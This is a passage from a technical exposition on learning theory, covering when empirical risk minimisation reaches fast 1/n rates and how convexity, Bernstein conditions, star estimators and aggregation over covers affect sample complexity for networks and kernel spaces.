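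The proof starts with one fixed f in H. Let rₙ(f) = Lₙ(f) − Lₙ(f_H), and choose α between 0 and 1. The excess loss differs from its mean by at most 2M², so Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that r(f) − rₙ(f) ≥ α(r(f) + ε) by

exp( −nα²(r + ε)² / (2[4M²r + 2M²α(r + ε)/3]) ) ≤ exp( −nα²ε / (8M²) )

with r = r(f). The permitted error α(r + ε) grows with the excess risk. Functions with a large excess risk may have a large variance, but we also need less precision to rule them out.

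Next, suppose a centre f has r(f) − rₙ(f) < α(r(f) + ε), and g lies within αε/(4M) of f in the supremum norm. The generalisation gaps of f and g differ by at most αε, and r(f) + ε is at most 2(r(g) + ε). Adding the two contributions gives r(g) − rₙ(g) < 3α(r(g) + ε). With α = 1/6, a union bound over the centres yields the probability in the theorem, and outside that event every f in H satisfies

r(f) − rₙ(f) < (r(f) + ε)/2

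The function f̂ minimises the empirical risk, so rₙ(f̂) ≤ 0. Hence r(f̂) < (r(f̂) + ε)/2, which gives r(f̂) < ε. By the obtuse-angle inequality, the mean squared distance from f̂ to f_H is also below ε. In a non-convex space, f̂ can have a small excess risk and still be far from f_H.

### When the faster rate pays

To keep the failure probability below δ, it is enough that

n ≥ (288M²/ε) · [ ln N(H, ε/(24M)) + ln(1/δ) ]

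Suppose the closed set in the earlier ten-dimensional example (M = R = 1, σ² = 1/4, δ = 0.05) is also convex. At ε = 0.1 the entropy bound is 10 ln 960, or about 68.7, and Theorem C* requires about 206,000 examples, compared with only 56,500 for Theorem C. The table also includes Sutherland's tighter version of the slow bound, with a cover of radius ε/100.

| ε | Theorem C | Sutherland's version | Theorem C* (convex H) |
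|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56,500 | 6,900 | 206,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 million | 830,000 | 2.7 million |
| 0.001 | 915 million | 98 million | 34 million |

Because of the constant 288, Theorem C* improves on Theorem C only when ε is below about 0.027, and on Sutherland's version only when ε is below about 0.003. These thresholds compare upper bounds, so they don't mean that ERM needs more data on a convex set when ε is large.

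Suppose the entropy of an infinite-dimensional space grows like (1/ε)^p. Theorem C then requires a sample size of order (1/ε)^(2+p), and Theorem C* requires one of order (1/ε)^(1+p). For the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], this reduces the sample size from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε². Chaining near the best function, as in the previous section, reduces it further to order (1/ε)^(3/2).

Convexity doesn't remove the cost of a large space, however. Shamir considers linear predictors w·x in d dimensions, with inputs of length at most 1, labels of absolute value at most Y, and weight vectors of length at most R, where R ≥ 2Y. This space is convex. For every method that returns a linear predictor, some distribution makes the expected excess risk at least a constant times the smallest of

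Y², (R² + dY²)/n and RY/√n

Known methods match this up to logarithmic factors. With Y = 1, R = 2 and d = 10,000, the 1/n term becomes the smallest only beyond about 25 million examples. At a million examples it is 0.010, while the 1/√n term is 0.002. In high dimensions, the slow 1/√n rate can therefore apply at any realistic sample size, even though the space is convex.

The bound M on the errors is less essential. In *Learning without Concentration*, Mendelson (2014) obtains sharp bounds for ERM with the squared loss on convex classes, without assuming that the functions or labels are bounded or that large values are very rare.

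### Two predictors are enough for the slow rate

Let H contain only the constant predictors −1 and +1. The labels are also ±1, and +1 has probability 1/2 + γ for a small γ > 0. The expected squared loss is 2 − 4γ for the predictor +1 and 2 + 4γ for −1, so choosing −1 instead of +1 increases the expected loss by 8γ.

ERM chooses the more common label in the sample. The number of +1 labels has mean n/2 + nγ and standard deviation about √n/2, so reliably identifying the better predictor requires about 1/γ² examples. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.005, the mean is 5,050 and the standard deviation is 50. ERM then picks the wrong predictor with probability about 16%, and its expected excess risk is about 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.0064. In general, γ = 1/(2√n) gives an expected excess risk of about 0.6/√n. No other rule for choosing between the two predictors has a smaller error probability both for this γ and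 for −γ, where −1 is the better predictor.

The excess loss of −1 relative to +1 is 4y, which has mean 8γ and variance 16(1 − 4γ²). As γ tends to zero, the mean tends to zero but the variance tends to 16, so the Bernstein constant must be at least about 2/γ, which grows without limit.

Now let H be the interval of constants from −1 to 1. The expected loss of a constant c is (c − 2γ)² plus the variance of the labels, so the best choice is c = 2γ. ERM returns the average label, and its expected excess risk is (1 − 4γ²)/n, or about 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. ERM no longer depends on identifying the more common label, so a small error in estimating γ causes only a small error in the prediction.

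The larger space also has a smaller minimum loss here, about 1 instead of about 2, so the average label does far better than either original predictor. Mendelson (2017), in *An optimal unrestricted learning procedure*, observes that methods restricted to H tend to perform poorly unless the problem has extra structure, such as convexity, and so studies methods that may return functions outside H.

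The improvement also depends on the curvature of the squared loss. With the absolute loss |c − y|, a constant c in [−1, 1] has expected loss 1 − 2γc, which is linear in c, so the best choice is an endpoint. ERM again has to identify the more common label, and the slow rate returns although the space is convex. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) notes that the Bernstein condition holds for convex spaces with strongly convex losses. For such losses, the expected loss at the midpoint of two predictions is lower than the average of their expected losses by at least a constant times the squared distance between them. If the loss is also Lipschitz with constant Λ and has strong-convexity constant μ, *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) gives B = 2Λ²/μ for a convex set of parameters.

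For classification with the zero-one loss, *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) states that even a class of two classifiers has rate 1/√n under the usual criterion, which compares the result with the best classifier in the class. A weaker criterion only requires an error of at most 1 + λ times the smallest error in the class, for some fixed λ > 0. For a finite class and a fixed distribution of inputs, the probability that ERM fails to meet this weaker criterion falls exponentially with n. In the example above, the smallest error rate is 1/2 − γ, so when γ is small compared with λ, both predictors meet the weaker criterion and ERM doesn't have to distinguish between them.

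### The general lower bound and its correction

Wee Sun Lee, Peter Bartlett and Robert Williamson presented *The Importance of Convexity in Learning with Squared Loss* at a conference in 1996. In the 1998 journal version, they claimed that the slow rate affects every space H whose closure in the L2 distance is not convex for some distribution of inputs. Every method that returns functions in H would then need at least order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples for some distribution of the labels. For a convex space with finite pseudo-dimension, they showed that order (1/ε)(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough.

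In their proof, they first look for bounded labels for which two different functions in H tie for best. In the two-predictor example, this happens at γ = 0. The second part shows that for each method and sample size, there are labels on which the method performs poorly. In *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, Mendelson and Williamson (2002) found a gap in the proof but could not settle whether the theorem was true.

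In 2008, Lee and colleagues published a *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"*, which concerned an error in the first part of the argument. For any closed, totally bounded set that is not convex, some function has two best approximations in the set. But the theorem concerns bounded labels, and Lee and colleagues did not know whether a bounded function with this property always exists.

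If H spans a finite-dimensional space, we can repair the proof by projecting the function that has two best approximations onto that space. This reduces the function's squared distance to every member of H by the same amount, so both remain best approximations. The projected function is bounded because it is a finite combination of bounded functions.

Lee and colleagues add that the lower bound also holds if there is a finite set of inputs on which the values of the functions in H form a set whose closure is not convex. This condition covers all the examples in their original paper, including sums of a fixed number of threshold units.

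It also covers the single ReLU neurons max(0, wx + b) on [−1, 1] with bounded weights, which do not form a convex set. At the inputs −1, 0 and 1, max(0, x) takes the values (0, 0, 1) and max(0, −x) takes the values (1, 0, 0), so their average takes the values (1/2, 0, 1/2). No single neuron takes these values. A neuron that is positive at both −1 and 1 is linear between them, so if it equals 1/2 at both ends, it also equals 1/2 at 0.

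We can also choose labels for which two neurons are tied for best. Let the three inputs be equally likely, let w and b lie between −2 and 2, and let the regression function take the values 1, −1 and 1. A neuron that is positive at both ends is a line on these points, and the best such line is the constant 1/3, with a mean squared distance of 8/9. The neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) both achieve the minimum, 2/3. If we raise the regression function at x = 1 by γ, the best neuron becomes max(0, (1 + γ)x), and any neuron that is zero at x = 1 has an excess risk of at least 2γ/3. With noisy labels, ERM needs about 1/γ² examples to identify the end with the larger average label, as in the two-predictor problem.

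Mendelson's *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (2008) restates the theorem in a form that avoids the gap. If some bounded labels have more than one best function in a compact, bounded class H, then every method that returns functions in H has a worst-case excess risk of at least c/√n for large n. The constant c depends on H and the range of the labels, but the power of n does not depend on the size of H.

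Mendelson also proves a lower bound for ERM in which the labels have no noise, so y = T(x) for some function T. Suppose T has two best approximations f₁ and f₂ in H. For each n, replace T by the function

T_λ = (1 − λ)T + λf₁, with λ of order 1/√n

This small shift makes f₁ the unique best function. The excess risk of f₂ is at most of order λ, but the variance of its excess loss stays above a positive constant. By the central limit theorem, with probability at least 1/4, the average loss of f₂ on the sample is lower than that of f₁ by at least a constant times 1/√n. If H is small enough to satisfy a uniform version of the central limit theorem, then with probability at least 5/6, no function whose excess risk is much smaller than 1/√n has such a low average loss. Both events occur with probability at least 1/12, and when they do, ERM has an excess risk of at least a constant times 1/√n.

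### Most targets are not hard

The target T_λ in this proof changes with the sample size. For a fixed target, ERM can be much faster. In the two-predictor example, the probability of the wrong choice is at most exp(−2nγ²), so with γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples it is below one in 100 million. The excess risk is exactly zero when γ = 0, because both predictors are then equally good. ERM has difficulty only when γ is close to zero but not equal to it, on a scale of 1/√n. (*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* accordingly uses a version of the Bernstein condition that allows several best functions and still gives a rate of 1/n.)

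Mendelson and Williamson showed that for non-convex spaces, the fast rate holds for most regression functions, with a bound that depends on the distance to those that have several best approximations in H. For the squared loss, a short calculation gives the constant. Let T be the regression function. Starting at f_H, move through T to the point

P = f_H + λ(T − f_H), with λ > 1

and suppose f_H is still a best approximation of P in H. Then E(f − P)² ≥ E(f_H − P)² for every f in H, and expanding both sides gives

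2λ · E[(f − f_H)(T − f_H)] ≤ E(f − f_H)²

The excess risk is r(f) = E(f − f_H)² − 2E[(f − f_H)(T − f_H)], and therefore

E(f − f_H)² ≤ κ · r(f), with κ = λ/(λ − 1)

This extends the obtuse-angle inequality to non-convex spaces. If H is convex, f_H remains the best approximation however far we move along the ray from f_H through the regression function, so λ can be arbitrarily large and κ falls to 1. For the predictors −1 and +1, the regression function is the constant 2γ. The ray from +1 through 2γ reaches zero, where both predictors are equally good, at λ = 1/(1 − 2γ), so κ = 1/(2γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.25 and 100 for γ = 0.005.

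The proof of Theorem C* works with 4κM² as the Bernstein constant, and the sample size is at most κ times as large. In the ten-dimensional example with ε = 0.01, a non-convex set with κ = 2 requires about 5.5 million examples, fewer than the 7.3 million of Theorem C. When κ is of order 1/ε, the bound is again of order 1/ε², apart from the entropy term. But κ depends on the unknown regression function, so we generally can't calculate this guarantee before seeing the data.

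*Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations* (Mendelson, 2008) proves that, under mild assumptions, every reasonable fixed target has a fast rate. For the losses |f(x) − y|^p with 1 < p < ∞, the Bernstein constant is proportional to λ/(λ − 1), where λ measures how far the ray from the target's best approximation in H through the target can continue before it comes arbitrarily close to a target with several best approximations. For p = 2, the upper and lower bounds nearly characterise the worst-case rate over a closed, convex set of targets that contains H. If the targets stay a positive distance away from those with several best approximations, the rate depends only on the size of H. If the distance is zero, the worst-case rate is no better than 1/√n.

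Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, use a related condition. A problem is η-stochastically mixable if E exp(−ηZ) ≤ 1 for the excess loss Z of every function in H. For a class of N functions with losses between 0 and V, the excess risk of ERM is then at most

6 · max(V, 1/η) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the two-predictor example, Z = 4y, and the largest permitted η is ¼ ln((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), which is about γ. For small γ and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 8γ, and so guarantees the right choice, once n exceeds about 2.8/γ². ERM actually reaches 95% confidence at about 0.7/γ².

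Mehta and Williamson also prove a partial converse. If the condition fails for every η > 0, even after we remove from H all functions within some fixed distance of f_H except f_H itself, then H contains another best function whose losses differ from those of f_H. They describe mixability as a kind of effective convexity, since it depends on the loss, the space and the distribution together.

### Networks of fixed size are not convex

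Single ReLU neurons do not form a convex space, as the example of |x|/2 showed, and neither do wider networks. A network with one input and one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons computes a piecewise linear function with at most k kinks. If two such networks each have k kinks and none in common, their average has 2k kinks, so it needs a wider network.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the set of functions generated by a fixed architecture is not convex if the architecture has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is locally Lipschitz and not a polynomial. They call a function a centre of a set if the line segment from it to every other function in the set stays inside the set. In a convex set, every function is a centre. They show that the functions of a fixed architecture have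 at most as many linearly independent centres as the network has parameters. But shifting the networks' inputs produces infinitely many linearly independent functions, so some of these functions are not centres and the set is not convex.

Polynomial activations can be exceptions. For a network with one input, one hidden layer of k neurons and the activation x^m, the hypothesis space is convex exactly when k ≥ m.

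Petersen and colleagues show that, for common activations including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the set of networks with a fixed architecture is not even nearly convex. For any ε, some average of networks is more than ε away from every network in the set. A small gap would have mattered little, because training finds only an approximate minimum anyway. Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by t multiplies the network function by t, so scaling leaves the set unchanged. If every average were within some ε of the set, scaling by 1/t would put every average within ε/t of it, for any t, so the closure of the set would be convex. Petersen and colleagues show that the closure would then contain every network with one hidden layer, of any width, and so could approximate every continuous function, which networks of a fixed size with these activations can't do.

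This scaling argument fails if the weights are limited, because we can no longer multiply the last layer by an arbitrary t. The gaps are then bounded but don't disappear, as the single neurons with w and b between −1/2 and 1/2 show.

Whether the gaps slow down ERM depends on the regression function. Different weights often compute the same function, for instance when we reorder the hidden neurons, but they don't give several best functions because their losses are identical. Networks that compute different functions can also be equally good, as the two neurons above show. Petersen and colleagues cite an earlier result that for networks with one hidden layer, a best approximation can't depend continuously on the target, even if one always exists. A small change in the regression function can therefore make the best network jump, as the best constant jumps from −1 to +1 when γ passes through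 zero. If the regression function is a network in H, κ is 1 and Theorem C* applies without convexity. For the single ReLU neurons with w and b between −1/2 and 1/2, with ε = 0.01 and M = 1, this reduces the required sample from about 1.5 million to about 535,000 examples.

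## Can fast rates be recovered on a non-convex space?

The 1/√n lower bound for non-convex spaces applies to methods that must return a function in H. Improper methods may return functions outside H, but their excess risk is still measured against f_H, the best function in H. For the squared loss, leaving H helps because the expected loss of the midpoint of two functions f and g is E(f − g)²/4 lower than the average of their expected losses.

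The hard case for ERM is two functions in H that have almost equal expected losses but lie far apart. Their average then has a much smaller expected loss than either function. If the two functions lie close together, ERM needs fewer examples to compare them.

### Learning over the convex hull

The convex hull of H consists of all weighted averages of functions in H. It is convex, so ERM over the hull has a fast rate whenever the hull is small enough. The best function in the hull is at least as good as f_H, so a bound on the excess risk relative to the hull also holds relative to H. For the predictors −1 and +1 from the previous section, ERM over the hull returns the average label.

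If H lies in a d-dimensional space, so does its hull, and the rate is d/n. But the hull of M functions can have M − 1 dimensions. *Empirical Entropy, Minimax Regret and Minimax Risk* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov, 2013) gives the rate of ERM over such a hull as the smaller of M/n and √(ln(eM/√n)/n), where the second applies when M is at least of order √n. For M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these are 0.1 and 0.018. Other improper methods reach (ln M)/n, which is 0.0007. Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson disproved the conjecture that ERM over the hull also reaches this rate.

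The hull of an infinite class can be much larger than the class. The threshold rules "1 when x ≥ t" have VC dimension 1, and their entropy on a sample grows only like ln(1/ε). Their weighted averages are nondecreasing functions with values between 0 and 1, whose entropy grows like 1/ε. The rate for ERM over the hull is therefore n^(−2/3), whereas other methods achieve (ln n)/n for the thresholds themselves. More generally, if the covering number of H in the L2 distance on the sample is at most (A/ε)^v, a standard theorem bounds the entropy of the hull by order (1/ε)^p with p = 2v/(v + 2). This exponent is always below 2, so the rate over the hull is still better than 1/√n, though for v = 20 it is only about n^(−0.52).

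### The star estimator

Jean-Yves Audibert proposed a method for finite classes that adds far fewer functions to H. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, extended its analysis to arbitrary classes. The star estimator has two steps:

1. Run ERM over H to obtain f̂.
2. Minimise the empirical risk again over all functions λf̂ + (1 − λ)f, with f in H and λ between 0 and 1. Return the minimiser, f_star.

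The second step searches the line segments that join f̂ to each other function in H. If H contains M functions, there are only M − 1 segments. The output mixes at most two functions from H. If H is convex, the segments already lie in H, so the method reduces to ERM.

Write Eₙ for the average over the sample. For every h in H, the star estimator satisfies

Lₙ(h) − Lₙ(f_star) ≥ c · Eₙ(f_star − h)²

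This is an obtuse-angle inequality on the sample, and it needs neither convexity nor any assumption about the distribution. Liang and colleagues prove it with c = 1/18, and Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, improves the constant to 1/9. To prove the inequality with 1/9 for the squared loss, let Δ be the left side, and let m be the function with the smallest empirical risk on the segment from f̂ to h. Consider the path from f_star to f̂, then to m, then to h. In each step, one end minimises the empirical risk over a segment that contains the other end, so the obtuse-angle inequality for that segment bounds the squared length of the step by the difference in empirical risk between its ends. Of the four functions, f_star has the smallest empirical risk and h the largest, so no difference exceeds Δ. Each step therefore has length at most √Δ, so the distance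 from f_star to h is at most 3√Δ, and Δ is at least a ninth of the squared distance.

In the earlier example, the predictors are −1 and +1, and each label equals +1 with probability 0.505. If 5,050 of 10,000 labels are +1, ERM returns +1, and the second step of the star estimator returns the average label, 0.01. If 4,990 labels are +1, ERM returns −1, but the second step returns −0.002. This small change in the sample reverses ERM's choice but hardly affects the star estimator. The average label has a much lower risk than either predictor, so the star estimator has an excess risk of about −0.98, compared with an expected +0.0064 for ERM.

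When excess risk can be negative, its average is less informative, because negative values on some samples can offset large positive values on others. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024) discuss the example of exponential weighting in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*. This method averages all M functions, with weights that fall exponentially with their losses. It has the optimal rate in expectation, but Audibert showed that it doesn't have this rate with high probability, whereas the star estimator does.

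### Offset Rademacher complexity

As before, let r(f) be the excess risk of f and rₙ(f) = Lₙ(f) − Lₙ(f_H). The geometric inequality with h = f_H gives

r(f_star) ≤ [r(f_star) − rₙ(f_star)] − c · Eₙ(f_star − f_H)²

The bracket typically grows in proportion to the distance between f_star and f_H, while the last term subtracts a multiple of the squared distance. A function far from f_H therefore cannot contribute much to the bound. Symmetrisation leads to the offset Rademacher complexity of a class G, which is the average over random signs of the largest value, over g in G, of

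(1/n) Σ [σᵢ g(xᵢ) − c g(xᵢ)²]

G contains the differences between the possible outputs of the method and f_H. Liang and colleagues show that, when the functions and labels are bounded, the expected excess risk of the star estimator is at most a constant times this complexity, with a smaller c.

The multiples tg of a single function g with Eₙg² = 1 illustrate why this gives a fast rate. If Z is the signed average of g, the largest value of tZ − ct² over t is Z²/(4c), which has mean 1/(4cn). The complexity is at most d/(4cn) for a d-dimensional space and at most (ln N)/(2cn) for N functions. The bound for N functions holds because, for each g, the exponential of 2c Σ [σᵢg(xᵢ) − cg(xᵢ)²] has mean at most 1. Without the quadratic term, Massart's lemma gave the slower rate √(ln N/n).

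For an infinite class, Liang and colleagues combine the finite bound with chaining. For any radii α ≤ η, the offset complexity is at most

(2/c) · ln N(G, η)/n + 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(G, u)) du, with u running from α to η

The first term accounts for choosing among the centres of a cover of radius η, and the integral accounts only for what remains within η of a centre. If the entropy grows like u^(−p) with p < 2, the best η is of order n^(−1/(2+p)), and the bound is of order n^(−2/(2+p)). Local Rademacher complexity gives the same rate under the Bernstein condition.

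The segments in the second step hardly enlarge the class, because joining every function to one fixed function introduces only one new parameter, λ, and adds at most about ln(2/ε) to the entropy. For M functions, this still raises the bound from (ln M)/n to ln(max(M, n))/n, an increase that Audibert's direct analysis avoids. The high-probability bound of Liang and colleagues also requires that, for all functions at once, the mean square on the sample is not much smaller than the true mean square. Kanade and colleagues remove this requirement for bounded functions and labels, including for infinite non-convex classes.

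Vijaykumar extends the method to other curved losses, such as the logistic loss. The probabilities that logistic models can predict do not form a convex set, and the slope of −ln p is unbounded, but the loss also curves more where it is steeper. For k categories, q features and weight vectors of length at most B, a regularised star estimator has an excess risk of order kq/n up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends only logarithmically on B, whereas the earlier covering bound for logistic regression was proportional to B.

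### Aggregation over a cover

The method of Rakhlin and colleagues uses a cover as part of the learning procedure. It splits 3n examples into three equal parts:

1. Use the first part to choose an empirical cover of H with radius ε, and divide H into cells by assigning each function to its nearest centre.
2. On the second part, run ERM separately in each cell.
3. On the third part, combine the N resulting functions with a method whose excess risk is at most of order (ln N)/n, such as the star estimator.

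The functions in one cell are within about ε of its centre, so the fluctuations are small when ERM is run in the cell that contains f_H. For entropy ε^(−p) with p < 2, they contribute about ε^(1−p/2)/√n, and the third step contributes ε^(−p)/n. The two terms balance at ε = n^(−1/(2+p)), as in the chaining bound above.

Combining the centres without the second step works when the problem is well-specified, meaning that the regression function lies in H. The excess risk of a centre is then its squared distance from the regression function, which is of order ε². In a misspecified problem, moving a distance ε away from f_H can raise the expected loss by order ε. For p = 1, the bound is then n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3).

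The table gives the rates for n = 10,000, without constants. The last column shows the general guarantee for ERM on a non-convex space in a misspecified problem.

| p | Aggregation, well-specified | Aggregation, misspecified | ERM, misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) = 0.002 | n^(−2/3) = 0.002 | n^(−1/2) = 0.010 |
| 4 | n^(−1/3) = 0.046 | n^(−1/4) = 0.100 | n^(−1/4) = 0.100 |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) = 0.215 | n^(−1/10) = 0.398 | n^(−1/10) = 0.398 |

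Rakhlin and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that the aggregation rates are optimal in general. For p ≤ 2, misspecification doesn't change the rate, even on a non-convex space. For p > 2, misspecification worsens the rate and aggregation does no better than ERM, so choosing a function outside H helps only when H is fairly small. The rate for p > 2 worsens gradually as the regression function gets farther from H. For p = 4 and n = 10,000, if the squared distance from the regression function to H is between 0.046 and 0.1, the bound is of the order of that squared distance.

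Aggregation achieves the rate v(1 + ln(n/v))/n for classes whose empirical covering numbers are at most (A/ε)^v, which include those of finite VC dimension or pseudo-dimension. For v = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.008, compared with √(v/n) = 0.032 for ERM. Lee and colleagues proved the same rate for convex classes, but aggregation does not require convexity. For some classes the logarithm is unavoidable even in well-specified problems.

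We can also choose cells that match the shape of H. Let H consist of all weighted averages of at most s of M given functions. This set is a union of convex hulls of s functions each, so we can use each hull as a cell. The rate is then (s/n) ln(eM/s), or the rate for the full hull of all M functions if that is smaller. With s = 5, M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the rate is 0.003, about a sixth of the 0.018 for the full hull.

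Convexity alone doesn't make ERM optimal for large classes. Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, discuss convex 1-Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional cube, where p = d/2. In well-specified problems with d ≥ 5, the worst-case rate of ERM is n^(−2/d) up to logarithmic factors, while the best possible rate is n^(−4/(d+4)). For d = 8, these rates are n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/3), as in the row for p = 4.

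In well-specified problems, a method can also reach the optimal rate without leaving H. Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints*, assume Gaussian noise and a class that contains the segments from one fixed function to all the others. Let M_loc(ε) be the largest number of functions, pairwise more than ε/c apart for a large constant c, that fit within distance ε of some function in H. The best possible mean squared error is of order ε², where ε is the largest radius with

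nε² ≤ ln M_loc(ε)

unless the squared diameter of H is smaller still. In d dimensions, ln M_loc is of order d, so the rate is d/n without a logarithm. The theorem also covers networks of a fixed architecture with bounded weights. Multiplying the last layer by a number between 0 and 1 keeps the weights within their limits, so the class contains the segment from the zero function to every network. But the result requires the regression function to be one of these networks.

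### A 1/n rate for ERM over transformers?

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rate of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary ERM over transformers. The theorem assumes bounded weights and inputs and a Lipschitz loss, but no explicit Bernstein condition. The result conflicts with earlier work. The theorem of Liang and colleagues covers ERM only on convex classes, and *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) notes that ERM is not minimax optimal for the squared loss on non-convex classes.

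The proof defines g(x) as the excess loss of f over f_H at the input x, averaged over the labels. Its main step amounts to

E g − 3 Eₙg = 2(E g − Eₙg) − E g − Eₙg ≤ 2(E g − Eₙg) − (E g² + Eₙg²)/M

The inequality relies on g² ≤ Mg, which holds only if 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ M at every input. Li and colleagues assert these bounds in the proof. Taking expectations of the pointwise inequality gives E g² ≤ M · E g, which is a Bernstein condition for g. The proof therefore assumes a stronger form of the condition it was supposed to avoid.

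For the squared loss, if f_H is the regression function, then g(x) = (f(x) − f_H(x))², which is never negative. In a misspecified problem, g is negative wherever f is closer than f_H to the regression function. In the previous section's example, the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) both minimise the risk. If f_H is the first and f the second, g takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at the three inputs. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is 2/3, so no M satisfies the Bernstein condition. In a convex space g can also be negative, but there the obtuse-angle inequality implies the condition.

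The proof's second gap concerns label noise. ERM guarantees that the average excess loss on the observed pairs is not positive, but the proof then replaces this excess loss with g, which averages out the noise. The absolute loss, which Li and colleagues list among the losses covered, gives a counterexample even though g is never negative. Suppose all inputs are identical, so the transformer can predict any number between −b and b by varying its final weights, and let the labels be ±b. This is the absolute-loss example from the previous section, scaled by b. ERM has to identify the more common label, and its expected excess risk can be of order b/√n. The theorem would bound this risk by a constant times (ln n)/n, which is too small for large n.

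If the loss is squared and the regression function lies in the class, the Bernstein condition does hold, and the standard argument gives a rate of 1/n times the entropy. This supports the rank-based version of the result in this case, because its entropy grows only logarithmically as the radius shrinks. The norm-based version has another error. Its covering lemma bounds the entropy at radius δ by a constant times 1/δ², but the theorem uses the logarithm of that bound as the entropy. Entropy of order 1/δ² is the case p = 2, which gives a rate of about 1/√n instead of 1/n.

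Li and colleagues take their symmetrisation step from *Fast Excess Risk Rates via Offset Rademacher Complexity* (2023), by Duan, Jiao and colleagues. Duan, Jiao and colleagues also describe their framework as free of the Bernstein condition, but with "minimum identifiability assumptions". Van der Laan's February 2026 guide still includes a Bernstein-type condition in its general recipe for ERM. For transformers with the squared loss, replacing ERM with the star estimator would remove the need for this condition.

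### Can these methods train a network?

None of these methods comes with an efficient algorithm for general networks. The star estimator begins with ERM, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Its second step trains another network f and the weight λ together while keeping the first network fixed. In practice, gradient descent could attempt both steps, at roughly the cost of training two networks. If each step comes within τ of its minimum empirical risk, the earlier proof still gives

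Lₙ(h) − Lₙ(f_star) ≥ Eₙ(f_star − h)²/16 − 2τ

so inexact training adds only a term of order τ to the excess risk. But to keep a rate of 1/n, τ must also be of order 1/n, and we usually can't verify this. Even for logistic regression, Vijaykumar leaves open whether the star estimator can run in polynomial time.

Aggregation over a cover is much further from practical use. If the entropy is 1/ε and n = 10,000, the prescribed radius is about 0.046, so the cover has about two billion cells, and each needs its own ERM. Prasadan and Neykov's method searches a tree of increasingly fine packings, and they say it can't be computed efficiently as stated.

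Enlarging the class can make computation easier. Kur and Rakhlin note that ERM over convex, piecewise linear functions with a fixed number of pieces is NP-hard, while ERM over all convex 1-Lipschitz functions is efficient. For networks, however, the convex hull contains averages of any number of networks. Minimising the squared loss over the mixing weights is a convex problem, but it has infinitely many variables.

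## How large are the covering numbers of kernel hypothesis spaces?

The functions with norm at most R in a kernel space form a ball, which is convex. ERM with the squared loss over this ball is a convex problem with n unknown coefficients, one for each example, so a computer can solve it. Theorem C* gives a fast rate. We still need the covering number, which depends mainly on how smooth the kernel is.

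Theorem C* also requires H to be compact. The formula f(x) = ⟨f, K(x, ·)⟩, used earlier, is called the reproducing property, and the full name of a kernel space is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every f in the ball satisfies

|f(x)| ≤ R √K(x, x) and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ R √( K(x, x) − 2K(x, x′) + K(x′, x′) )

If the kernel is continuous and the domain is compact, the functions in the ball share a bound on their values and on how fast they vary. The ball is also closed, so by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem it is compact in the supremum norm. Its covering numbers are therefore finite, although its VC dimension is infinite for strictly positive definite kernels.

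This fails on the whole real line. The functions exp(−(x − c)²) with c = 0, 10, 20, … all have norm 1 in the Gaussian kernel space, and any two of them differ by almost 1 somewhere, so no finite number of small balls covers them. *Asymptotic analysis on a non-standard Hilbert space of non-absolutely integrable functions* (2025) bounds covering numbers for kernel spaces on all of d-dimensional space, but measures distance in the norm of a different Hilbert space.

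### Covers from smoothness

Take a bounded region in d dimensions with a smooth boundary. Let H be the Sobolev ball of radius R, the functions for which the squares of all derivatives up to order s have integrals adding up to at most R². When s > d/2, the Sobolev space is itself a kernel space, and Cucker and Smale give the supremum-norm bound

ln N(H, ε) ≤ (CR/ε)^(d/s) + 1

We can derive the exponent by cutting the region into cubes of side h. If the derivatives of order s are bounded, a polynomial of degree s − 1 approximates the function on each cube to within order h^s. For accuracy ε we need h of order ε^(1/s), which means about (1/ε)^(d/s) cubes, each with a fixed number of coefficients. Functions in the Sobolev ball can have large derivatives in small regions, which need smaller cubes, but the exponent stays the same. With one input and one derivative, the entropy is of order 1/ε,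 as for the Lipschitz functions.

The constant C depends on the region and on s. Cucker and Smale take the bound from a general theorem of Edmunds and Triebel and remark that an explicit value for C would be useful.

If a kernel has derivatives of every order, its ball lies inside Sobolev balls of every order. Cucker and Smale obtain

ln N(H, η) ≤ (C_h R/η)^(2d/h) for every h > d

We can make the exponent as small as we like by choosing a large h, so the entropy grows more slowly than any power of 1/η. But the bound doesn't specify how C_h depends on h, so we can't use it to calculate a numerical limit on the entropy at a particular accuracy.

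### Entropy from eigenvalues

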